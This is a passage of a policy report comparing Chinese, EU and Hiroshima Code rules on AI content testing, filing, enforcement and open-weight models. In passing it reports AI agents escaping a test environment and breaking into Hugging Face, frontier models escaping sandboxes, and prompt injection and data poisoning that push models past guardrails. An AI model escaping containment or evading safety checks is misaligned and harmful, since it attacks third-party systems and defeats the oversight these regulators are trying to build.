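China's rules treat some statements as safety failures, and a national standard limits how often a model may make them. Neither the EU Code nor the Hiroshima Code contains a comparable list of forbidden content. The EU Code mainly addresses models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Under the Hiroshima Code, developers should watch for disinformation and threats to democratic values, but they decide how to respond.

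### Illegal information as a defect

Version 3.0 of TC260's framework lists illegal output among the model's inherent flaws, like hallucination, so a developer is supposed to treat a banned statement as a fault in the product. An attacker can insert malicious instructions into a prompt and lead the model to "bypass safety guardrails and output illegal information" (2.1.1(c), translated from the Chinese). Without an attacker, false or biased training data can still disturb the alignment of the model's values, make its output less accurate and "even" lead it to produce illegal information (2.1.3(a)).

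TC260 also considers how such statements affect society. OhmyNews found that version 3.0 addresses these effects in entries on ideological security and cognitive warfare (the use of information to change how a population thinks).

These concerns date from the framework's first version. DLA Piper's *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) lists version 1.0's risks in a table with a separate "cognitive" category for information cocoons and cognitive warfare. By the time of version 2.0, China Daily (2025) described "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation" as familiar topics, and Sheehan and Singer saw that version's new concerns as additions to the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on content.

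Version 3.0 sensibly adds a separate entry for data poisoning, because a company that carelessly collects banned text needs better filters, while one whose data an attacker has altered needs better security.

TC260 does not explain in these entries what counts as illegal information, so a developer has to look at China's binding rules and the standards that support them.

### From core socialist values to 31 risks

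China's binding duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve values that includes patriotism, harmony and, as the Communist Party understands them, democracy and freedom. The same article bans content that incites people to subvert state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity, along with terrorist propaganda, pornography and other material that many countries restrict.

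A company cannot easily test a model for patriotism or harmony. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that the Measures govern services directly, and TC260's technical requirements supply the practical detail. TC260 issued the first final version, TC260-003, in February 2024. That version already had sections on a library of banned keywords, a bank of questions for testing a model's answers, and another for testing its refusals. CSET highlighted the document's guidance on questions about China's political system and history.

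TC260-003 became the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) issued the standard, and Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. The "T" in its number means it is a recommended standard, but it supports filing, so companies have a strong reason to follow it.

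Appendix A of SAMR and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight violations of core socialist values, from inciting subversion to spreading "false and harmful information".
- Nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender, age or health.
- Five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property.
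- Seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy.
- Two risks for sensitive services such as medical information: badly inaccurate answers and useless ones.

Most of this list would be familiar to a European lawyer. The political items are mostly in the first group, which includes "harming the national image" alongside terrorism and ethnic hatred. The list has no entry for loss of control or help with biological weapons, so a good result is little evidence of safety on either.

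The standard also requires training data to be largely free of "illegal and unhealthy" information, a broader term than the framework's. It mainly means anything in the first four groups, including violations of business ethics, which need not be crimes. A draft companion standard, SAMR and SAC's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, covers training data in more detail. CSET observed that, under it, safety includes censoring criticism of party rule.

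### How the standard tests a model

A company has to check its training data before it checks the model. It may not collect data from a source if more than 5 per cent of a sample is illegal or unhealthy. After collection, it must repeat the check and then filter all the data. If it uses foreign data, it must combine this with domestic data in a reasonable proportion, though SAMR and SAC do not specify the proportion.

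| What the assessor tests | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Not applicable | 4,000 items checked by hand and 10% of the data checked by software, for each type of data | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |
| The model's answers | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions checked by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
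| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions covering the first 17 risks | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The standard's main text sets the 5 per cent limit for data sources and the 90 per cent pass mark for answers. The other pass marks are in an appendix marked "for reference", so they are not legal limits. Under the standard, companies should update the question banks every month and the keyword library of at least 10,000 entries every week.

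Without the requirement in the last row of the table, a model could pass by refusing everything. The main text requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal or unhealthy content, and to answer all others.

Suppose a company has written 500 questions that its model should refuse. It needs at least 20 for each of the 17 risks, or 340 in total, and can choose the subjects of the other 160. An assessor picks 300 questions at random, and the model must refuse at least 285 of them. The assessor then picks 300 from another bank of 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 15.

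These pass marks apply to each bank as a whole, so a model could pass while refusing every question about China's political system. The bank of questions a model should answer needs only 20 on that subject, and a random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. A model that refused all 12 and answered everything else would have a refusal rate of 4 per cent, which is low enough to pass.

The opposite problem is also possible. If only 20 of the 500 questions to refuse were about subverting state power, a model could answer all 12 or so that appeared in the sample and still refuse 96 per cent of the sampled questions. No sensible Chinese company would launch such a model, because doing so would still break the Interim Measures. A minimum score for each risk would fix both problems.

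CSET's introduction to its translation says it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts of the standard when Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### Manipulation, rights and democratic values

The EU Code addresses the effects of what a model says. It covers harmful manipulation partly because this could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. The definition does not depend on which opinion a model spreads, so a model that could deceive millions of voters would be a concern whether it favoured the government or the opposition.

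Appendix 1.1 of the EU code's safety chapter gives examples of other systemic risks, including illegal, hateful and false content and risks to freedom of expression and information. A signatory may therefore have to consider whether its model widely suppresses legitimate speech. The nearest Chinese equivalent is the 5 per cent limit on unnecessary refusals, which is far more precise but does not protect criticism of the state.

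The Hiroshima Code covers a similar concern with much less procedure. It says developers should consider threats to democratic values and human rights when testing a system, including the facilitation of disinformation, and should support research on avoiding disinformation. The code does not define democratic values or say how much disinformation would be too much.

Europe does restrict what people may say, but mostly through laws outside the EU Code. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to deal with illegal content, and other EU and national laws, such as Germany's ban on Holocaust denial, determine what is illegal. *Why Europe's Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won't Stop Russia's Next Move* (Mako, 2026) explains that the Digital Services Act also obliges platforms to reduce systemic risks such as disinformation, while the AI Act has transparency rules for generated content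 and prohibits certain manipulative techniques. Comparing the Chinese standard with the EU Code alone would make Europe look more permissive than it is.

The main difference in method is that Chinese rules hold a model's provider responsible for each kind of banned answer, whereas European law leaves much of the enforcement to platforms, courts and other regulators. Mako argues that the European approach is poorly prepared for networks of AI agents, which can run many false personas at once and change tactics as people respond. Removing individual posts does little against such a network. The Chinese tests have much the same weakness because they check individual answers rather than what a group of agents does over several weeks.

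### A question about 1989 and a false message to voters

Suppose a student asks a chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, when the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing. The Chinese standard does not mention the event. Under the standard, a model should answer questions about history, and this one is not obviously extreme. But the answer must not harm the national image or undermine social stability, and an assessor could decide that a full account of the killings does both.

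The standard might count against a model in one test for refusing a question and in another for answering it frankly. A short answer that repeated the official account would pass both tests. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer that answer to a refusal, although many may find it safer to block the question.

The EU Code does not specifically require a company to answer the student in any particular way, and one evasive answer would not be a systemic risk. The Hiroshima Code has no rule for the question either, though concealing a massacre would be hard to reconcile with its commitment to human rights. In practice the developer decides how its model answers. According to Fortune (2026), for example, Anthropic has tried to make its Claude models politically "even-handed" and reports a score of 94 per cent on its own evaluation.

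Suppose someone asks the same chatbot to write a thousand personal messages telling voters that election day has moved. In China, this would clearly be "false and harmful information". The model should refuse, and writing even one such message would count as a failure.

An EU signatory should have assessed before release whether its model made such campaigns much easier. If the risk was unacceptable, it would have needed safeguards, which might include refusing requests like this, though the EU Code does not require refusal. If the messages appeared on a social network, the platform would have duties under the Digital Services Act, and national election law might apply to the sender. Under the Hiroshima Code, the developer should have considered disinformation during testing but could choose its own response. All three systems recognise a duty to label AI-generated content, but a person trying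 to mislead voters would probably remove the label.

A well-run company could therefore give the same answer to the false election request under all three systems, but the systems differ on the question about 1989.

### How often do Chinese models refuse?

The best recent measurement comes from Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a peer-reviewed study in PNAS Nexus. They put 145 political questions to models developed in China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused much more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors.

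According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, the study covered nine models. The Chinese ones refused 30 to 60 per cent of the questions, and the Western ones refused 0 to 3 per cent. The lower end of the Chinese range may be wrong. JadeGate's *What Chinese LLMs Censor (And What They Don't)*, a much weaker source, gives these rates for questions in Chinese:

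| Model | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |

If the figure for ChatGLM is right, the differences among Chinese developers are nearly as striking as the gap between China and the West. These developers are all under the same national rules, so they evidently have some freedom in how cautiously they apply them.

Pan and Xu also compared answers to less sensitive questions, to test whether Chinese models refuse more often because they are less capable or serve a different market. The gap was smaller on these questions, and Pan and Xu concluded that differences in technology and markets could not fully explain it. This is good evidence that political sensitivity itself affects the answers.

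Pan and Xu's study is weaker evidence about the present standard because they compiled the questions in June 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect and more than two years before GB/T 45654-2025 did. Some of the models they tested, such as GPT-3.5, are also long out of date. JadeGate cites newer results from ChinaBench, in which DeepSeek V3.2 refused 92 per cent of prompts and Kimi K2.5 refused 82 per cent. ChinaBench used different questions and does not appear to be peer-reviewed, so these figures cannot show that censorship has increased.

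A refusal rate of 30 or 60 per cent is not directly comparable with the standard's 5 per cent limit. That limit applies to questions a model should answer, and Chinese assessors might put many of Pan and Xu's questions in the bank of questions it should refuse.

Refusals are also the easiest kind of censorship to notice, because the user knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere. *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Chinese chatbots sometimes repeated official narratives instead. A confident answer that leaves out the important facts gives no sign that anything is missing, so a model could refuse less often and become less informative.

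Models from outside China can pick up official Chinese narratives too. A study in Nature of Chinese state media's influence identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open dataset for training language models. Fortune reports that several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media at rates of 3 to almost 10 per cent. Remembering these phrases does not mean that the models endorse them or act as censors, but it does mean that an American model is not automatically a neutral standard for judging a Chinese one.

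### Political security and free expression

Chinese officials defend content controls as protection against hostile states and people who want to cause unrest. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* (September 2026) summarises an article in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put political security first among six risks of AI. He wrote that hostile forces could use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours at low cost. In his view, this threatens China's political system and official ideology.

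According to United Daily News (2026), his ministry had made a related argument in April, warning that foreign opponents could fill the internet with false political claims so that AI models would learn them in training or find them in searches. It wanted companies to check where their data came from and keep records so they could trace it.

Europe faces this danger too. Mako reports that Russian networks have published millions of low-quality articles designed to enter training data, and that major Western chatbots have repeated pro-Kremlin claims. A quarter of the foreign disinformation operations that the EU's diplomatic service detected in 2025 involved AI tools. Checking data sources is a reasonable response to propaganda, wherever it comes from.

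But the argument supports only part of the Chinese list. The threat of foreign lies is a good reason to stop a model from spreading invented stories, and the ban on "false and harmful information" already does that. That threat does not explain why a model should withhold true information that could count as "harming the national image", such as a report about a corrupt official or a badly handled epidemic.

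The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* whether models would write flyers and poems criticising political authorities in different countries. It warned that applications built on many major models could spread one government's restrictions to people elsewhere, even if nobody intended this. The Board bases its objection on international human rights law, which protects political criticism and limits a government's power to restrain it.

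The Chinese categories apply to every AI service offered to the public in the country, whereas a user who dislikes one company's policy elsewhere can try another model. The categories also protect the government that wrote them from criticism, which is the speech a state has the strongest motive to suppress. A defender of the Chinese approach could reply that every developer restricts its models and that China at least publishes its categories. Companies elsewhere often make such choices privately, and users did not elect them, which is a fair criticism of those companies.

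## Who checks that developers comply?

The TC260 Framework, the EU Code and the Hiroshima Code are all voluntary, but regulators in China and the EU have powers over developers. In China, the CAC has to accept a public chatbot before it can launch. In the EU, the AI Office can question a developer and examine its model, and the Commission can impose a fine. Nobody has comparable powers under the Hiroshima Code.

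Even in China, no authority enforces the framework itself. Companies' binding duties come from other rules, especially those on filing. But Wen Yuheng points out that regulators can still use version 3.0 as a benchmark, which gives companies a reason to follow it. In the interview that 杭州网 published, he also said that customers may put more trust in companies that do.

### Filing in China, step by step

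Article 17 of the Interim Measures on generative AI requires some providers to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. Han Kun lawyers 解石坡 and 赵攀 (2023) explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that the duty applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". These are services that could influence what the public thinks or move people to act together, such as a chatbot open to everyone. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

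Guangzhou's city government describes the procedure in a guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. Suppose a start-up in the city has trained its own model and wants to launch a chatbot:

1. The start-up contacts the provincial office of the CAC and obtains a filing form.
2. It tests its own service and writes a security assessment report. The national standard's content tests supply much of the method.
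3. It submits the report with its service agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It also describes its algorithm and training data.
4. It gives the regulator test accounts, some with the extra content filters switched on and some without them.
5. Provincial officials review the documents and test the service. If it fails, the start-up corrects the documents or adjusts the model in line with their comments, and tries again.
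6. If it passes, the province sends the case to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and makes its own technical assessment. A start-up that fails at this stage has to restart the filing.
7. A successful start-up receives a filing number, and the CAC adds the service to a public list.

A company that builds its product on a model someone else has already filed can use a lighter procedure called registration, which doesn't require a security assessment report. A separate procedure, algorithm filing, covers how an algorithm works and what it is for.

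Requiring unfiltered test accounts is sensible. A chatbot may refuse a question because the model has learned to refuse it or because a keyword filter blocked it, and the user sees much the same result. An official with both a filtered and an unfiltered account can tell these cases apart and better judge what would happen if someone got around the filter.

Despite its name, model filing works more like a licence than a notification, but its legal nature is unsettled. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, found that lawyers disagree about what kind of administrative act the older algorithm filing is, and criticised the vague limits on what companies must submit and the lack of public information. The same doubt about model filing would matter to a company that the CAC had turned down, because the company would probably have a better chance in court if the refusal counted as a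 formal decision than if the CAC were only keeping a register. The Guangzhou guide explains how to reapply but doesn't mention an appeal.

Filing is now routine. The CAC had counted 868 filed services by April 2026, according to Hogue-Spears (2026) in *China’s AI rules decide launch dates. Europe’s will too*. Outlook India reports that Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished the Interim Measures. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public sixteen days after the measures took effect, after adapting the review systems it had built for its search engine.

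Companies that skip the procedure risk losing access to users. In July 2023, shortly before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services, telling their developers that they lacked the necessary licences. Local regulators have since acted against unfiled services, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. Hogue-Spears cites a Xinhua report that the first stage of a national campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and services by July 2026. That number is good evidence of active policing but very weak evidence about frontier models, because China has only a handful of developers at that level.

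### The Cybersecurity Law, agents and the missing AI law

China has also begun to write AI into its general laws, with an article in the amended Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Zhang Linghan (2026), in *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障*, says the article supports research and calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and supervision. Zhang, who heads the institute for AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, wants regulators to define the duties of those who develop and use AI next. The article is therefore a basis for later rules, and developers could not work out from it which tests to run.

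The amendment also bases penalties for violating network security duties on the consequences, with separate levels for "serious" and "especially serious" harm. In minor cases, officials can simply order the company to fix the problem. A company could face the higher penalties if its poorly protected AI service caused a major security breach, but these penalties don't limit how capable a model may be.

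In April 2026, ten government departments issued a trial guideline on AI ethics that introduced another form of outside review. The University of Turku reports that, under the guideline, organisations working on AI should set up internal ethics committees and connect their reviews to algorithm filing. Government departments organise a further expert review for high-risk work, such as systems that make autonomous decisions where safety is critical. This expert review could in principle catch dangers that a content test misses.

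The CAC and other departments published a policy on AI agents on 8 May 2026. Besides the grading scheme for agents, it calls for limits on what they may decide and a platform to register them. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say. Mondaq's guide to agent risks points out that this is a policy document. Companies can expect regulators to turn it into rules, but it carries no penalties of its own.

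In July 2026, China's standards authority approved a plan for a national standard called *Basic Safety Requirements for Agent Applications*. Unlike the recommended standard for generative AI services, it will be mandatory, as indicated by the "Q" in its plan number, 20263116-Q-252. The industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026) describes the standard as being for agents that serve the public. It reports that the central cyberspace authorities are responsible for the standard and that China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, leads the drafting.

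China still has no general AI law. On 31 July 2026, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, said the government would speed up work on one. He promised a balance between development and safety but gave no date.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers spent the intervening year in "technical compliance dialogues" with the AI Office. They also had to notify the Commission once they knew they were developing one of the most advanced models. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these talks remain the "first tool of choice". The AI Office can now use stronger powers if talking isn't enough:

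- It can request documents and other information.
- It can evaluate a model, using its own staff or outside experts.
- It can require the provider to reduce a risk.
- It can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can seek a fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of an evaluation. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators can ask for the source code, the model's weights, the servers that host it, and as much access as the company's employees have. They can also require the company to switch off logging that would record their work. This precaution is useful because a developer who saw the test questions could train the next model to pass them.

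In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it formally opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. This requires a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. The EU has no equivalent of China's filing number, but it can stop a launch if it learns of the danger in time.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, because 3 per cent of 500 million is 15 million. Above that, the percentage applies:

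| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The maximum fine is therefore harshest for small providers. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, it is 15 per cent of turnover. But the Commission must keep each fine proportionate to the seriousness and length of the offence.

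Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act intentionally or negligently, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model, or ignoring an order to reduce a risk. When it sets the amount, the Commission must consider commitments the provider made under a code of practice, so signing the EU Code can affect a fine.

### What had happened by December 2026

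The AI Office used its new powers within a month, when it sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler acts for providers of general-purpose AI models and 29 August was a Saturday.

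The AI Office asked some companies about the security of their models, their use of independent evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. The office didn't name the companies, but the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that they included leading developers. It sent other questions, about copyright and transparency, to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined the informal talks. This second set of requests doesn't count as action on catastrophic risk.

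The Commission was particularly concerned about a series of incidents that summer. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had reported similar events. All the companies answered the first round of questions, and on 6 November the AI Office sent more to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The office asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe, which models caused them, and what the companies had changed.

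In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews, that the AI Office was investigating both companies. Virkkunen was more cautious in November, saying that requests for information always come first and that an investigation was possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It is safest to say that the Commission was making formal inquiries. By early December, it had not announced a fine or restricted a model under these powers.

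On 2 December, the Commission also questioned Google, Apple and Meta about apps that create fake nude images. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that it acted under the Digital Services Act, so those requests don't count as enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models.

Four months is too short a time to call the AI Office weak, especially as regulators usually begin with questions. Virkkunen's account is more worrying. She said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In her view, companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Even a large fine would not enable a company to report an incident it hasn't noticed.

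In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has started to address this by building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but has published few details.

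The law may also be an obstacle. Constantin notes that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. The agents escaped during tests, and the Act mainly covers models that providers place on the European market. If the lawyers who read it narrowly are right, the AI Office has strong powers over a model once it is on sale, but its powers over the same model in a laboratory are uncertain.

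### When, what and by whom

Reporting under the Hiroshima Code is voluntary, and the OECD doesn't check whether developers' answers are true. A false answer might break consumer or securities law in some countries, but those laws apply with or without the Code.

| | China | EU | Hiroshima Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before launch, with campaigns afterwards | Mostly after release, with urgent orders possible earlier | When a participant submits its annual report |
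| Object | The public service | The model | The company's own account of its practices |
| Assessors | The company, then provincial and national officials | The company and evaluators it hires, then the AI Office or experts it appoints | The company alone |
| Publicity | A list of filed services | Little about individual cases so far | The full reports |
| Appeal | Correct and reapply; any further appeal is unclear | Written reply, access to the file, then the Court of Justice | No ruling to appeal against |

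As in risk grading, it matters whether officials test the service or the model. Testing a service with its filters and terms of use shows how it will respond to ordinary users, while testing the model is better for finding dangerous abilities.

The EU has the more detailed rules on independent assessors. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and review the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, and the company can object. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is a reasonable compromise because few people can test frontier models well and many of them have worked with the companies that make them. The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's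 *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

Chinese officials are independent of the companies they assess, which is an advantage over a system that relies on the developer's word. But they are not independent of the government, which matters a great deal when they judge whether an answer harms the country's image, though little when they check whether a chatbot leaks personal data. Another problem is that China Mobile is leading the work on the new agent standard, which it may later have to follow itself.

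The Hiroshima scheme has the weakest checks but is the most open, since anyone can read a company's report. China's public list shows that a service passed but not how well it did. The EU protects business secrets, and the Commission didn't publicly identify the companies that received its first safety questions. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed report on how a model helps with a cyberattack could be useful to attackers. But outsiders can't learn much about the quality of the testing in China or the EU.

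A company facing an EU fine has much better protection against an unfair decision than a Chinese start-up whose filing fails. The EU procedure gives the company at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and lets it see the documents behind them. The Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine, though it can also increase it. These rights slow enforcement, and the Commission has to build a case unless the danger is urgent. The CAC can stop a dangerous product more quickly because it can keep a service off the market by withholding a filing number.

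### Is Chinese oversight stricter?

Chinese oversight is stricter than European oversight for a company launching a public chatbot. The company must let officials test its service before launch, and it can't proceed if they are dissatisfied. A European provider can release a general-purpose model without waiting for permission.

Hogue-Spears argues that Europe has built its own version of this gate. He relies mainly on a rule that lets authorities act when an AI system lacks the right documents or registration. That rule is a good comparison for products such as medical software, but the AI Office doesn't supervise frontier models that way.

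The claim that China is strict on content and light on frontier capability is also largely correct. The 2024 draft of its standard for generative AI services focused primarily on content the Communist Party finds objectionable, according to CSET's introduction to a translation of the draft, *Cybersecurity Technology*. The final standard lists 31 risks but still omits loss of control and biological weapons, so officials would have to go beyond the list to catch either.

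The exemption in Article 2 is just as important, because it applies where an outside check would be most valuable. A Chinese laboratory could train a model capable of serious cyberattacks and use it internally without filing. It might also be able to publish the weights without filing, since a file that people download and run themselves is arguably not a service that generates content for the public.

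On paper, the EU has much stronger powers to check compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the AI Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. Chinese regulators have no published equivalent of its power to inspect a frontier model's weights specifically for systemic risk. But the Commission has so far mostly asked questions, while the CAC has years of experience in testing services and rejecting some, so developers have more reason to fear the CAC's more modest powers.

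Chinese officials are also paying more attention to dangerous capabilities. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that escape from sandboxes and attack real systems. China relies on developers' duties, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea Anthropic supports. Its methods could work for frontier risks if the tests covered those risks.

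China could add tests for cyberattacks or biological threats to its existing filing procedure, because the CAC already has provincial testers, unfiltered accounts and the power to refuse a filing. Extending the procedure to models that companies keep for themselves or publish as weights would be harder, because the government would have to change who must file and require an inspection before the developer had a service to inspect.

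## What happens when a Chinese model is offered in the European Union?

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A Chinese developer has the same duties as an American or French one, and a filing number from the CAC doesn't exempt it from any of them. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a law firm's guide to the EU Code, notes that the term "provider" includes those who offer a model for free. Under the Commission's guidelines, uploading a model's weights to a public repository can count as placing it on the market.

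European companies have good reasons to want Chinese models. 张颖 (2026) reports in *欧盟的“有条件需要”* that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product management software, and that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92 per cent when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. Companies can also run open-weight models on their own hardware, so a foreign supplier can't cut them off. This became more important to Europeans in June 2026, when US export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide.

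Suppose a developer in Chengdu has trained an open-weight model and wants to publish it for anyone to download, including people in Europe. The developer's duties depend mainly on how much computing power it used for training.

### Is the model above the threshold?

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Many Chinese models use only part of their network for each token, so the formula counts only the active parameters.

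The Chengdu model has 50 billion active parameters, and the developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) = 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations

This is just above the 10²⁵ operations at which the AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, is well below it:

| | Chengdu model | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 50 billion | 37 billion |
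| Training tokens | 36 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Estimated operations | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Share of the threshold | 108% | 33% |

Putting DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion parameters into the formula would wrongly give about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the threshold. 张颖 makes a related mistake in claiming that frontier Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters have the full systemic-risk duties. The Act's presumption depends on compute, and DeepSeek-V3 has far more than 70 billion parameters but is still below the threshold.

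Stopping training a little earlier might not keep the Chengdu developer's model under the threshold. At 33 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under it, but compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data also counts under the Act. If these added 2 per cent, the model would exceed the threshold. The formula is also approximate, so a developer this close to the threshold would need a more careful calculation based on its hardware records.

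A model trained on 33 trillion tokens would be about as dangerous as one trained on 36 trillion. The Act partly accounts for this by letting a provider above the compute threshold argue that its model exceptionally carries no systemic risk, and by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach justify it. A model like DeepSeek-V3 could therefore still face the stricter duties despite its low training compute.

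### What the open-source exemption covers

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some paperwork, but only if the model carries no systemic risk.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Exempt | Required |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
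| Representative in the EU, for a foreign provider | Exempt | Required |
| Policy on EU copyright law | Required | Required |
| Public summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Not required | Required |

A model counts as open source under the Act only if its provider publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must also let people use, modify and redistribute the model freely, so an open-weight model whose licence bans commercial use doesn't qualify.

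A new model with the same compute as DeepSeek-V3 could qualify if its licence were free enough. Its developer would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Providers of models that were already on the market when these duties began in August 2025, including DeepSeek-V3, have until August 2027 to comply.

The Chengdu developer loses the exemption because its model is above the threshold. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Developers usually plan the size of a model and its training data in advance, so the notification may be due before training is finished. The developer must also appoint a representative in the EU and meet all the duties in the right-hand column.

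The developer could try to avoid this by excluding Europe from the model's licence, as Tencent has done with some of its Hunyuan models. If a European company still built the model into a product for the EU market, that company would become the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines. It would have to document and test a model it hadn't trained, so a careful company would choose a different model.

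A European company that only fine-tunes the Chengdu model is in a much easier position. Under the guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new model only if its fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the original training compute. A third of 1.08 × 10²⁵ is 3.6 × 10²⁴, more than DeepSeek used to train V3. Almost no customer will reach that level, so most of the responsibility for the model will stay with the company in Chengdu.

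### Which Chinese documents could the company reuse?

Suppose the company also runs a public chatbot in China on the same model, so it has already been through filing. It could use some of those documents in Europe:

| Chinese filing document | Use in Europe | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the algorithm and training data | Largely reusable | Translate it, and add details such as training compute and energy use |
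| Rules for labelling training data | Reusable | Translate them as part of the account of how the company trained the model |
| Records of data sources and checks | Partly reusable | Turn them into a public summary, and check the sources against EU copyright law |
| Service agreement and privacy policy | Rewrite | Apply EU consumer and data protection law |
| Security assessment report | Rewrite | Keep relevant results, for example on discrimination, and add tests for systemic risks |
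| Test questions and blocked keywords | Mostly irrelevant | Keep the questions on subjects such as privacy |

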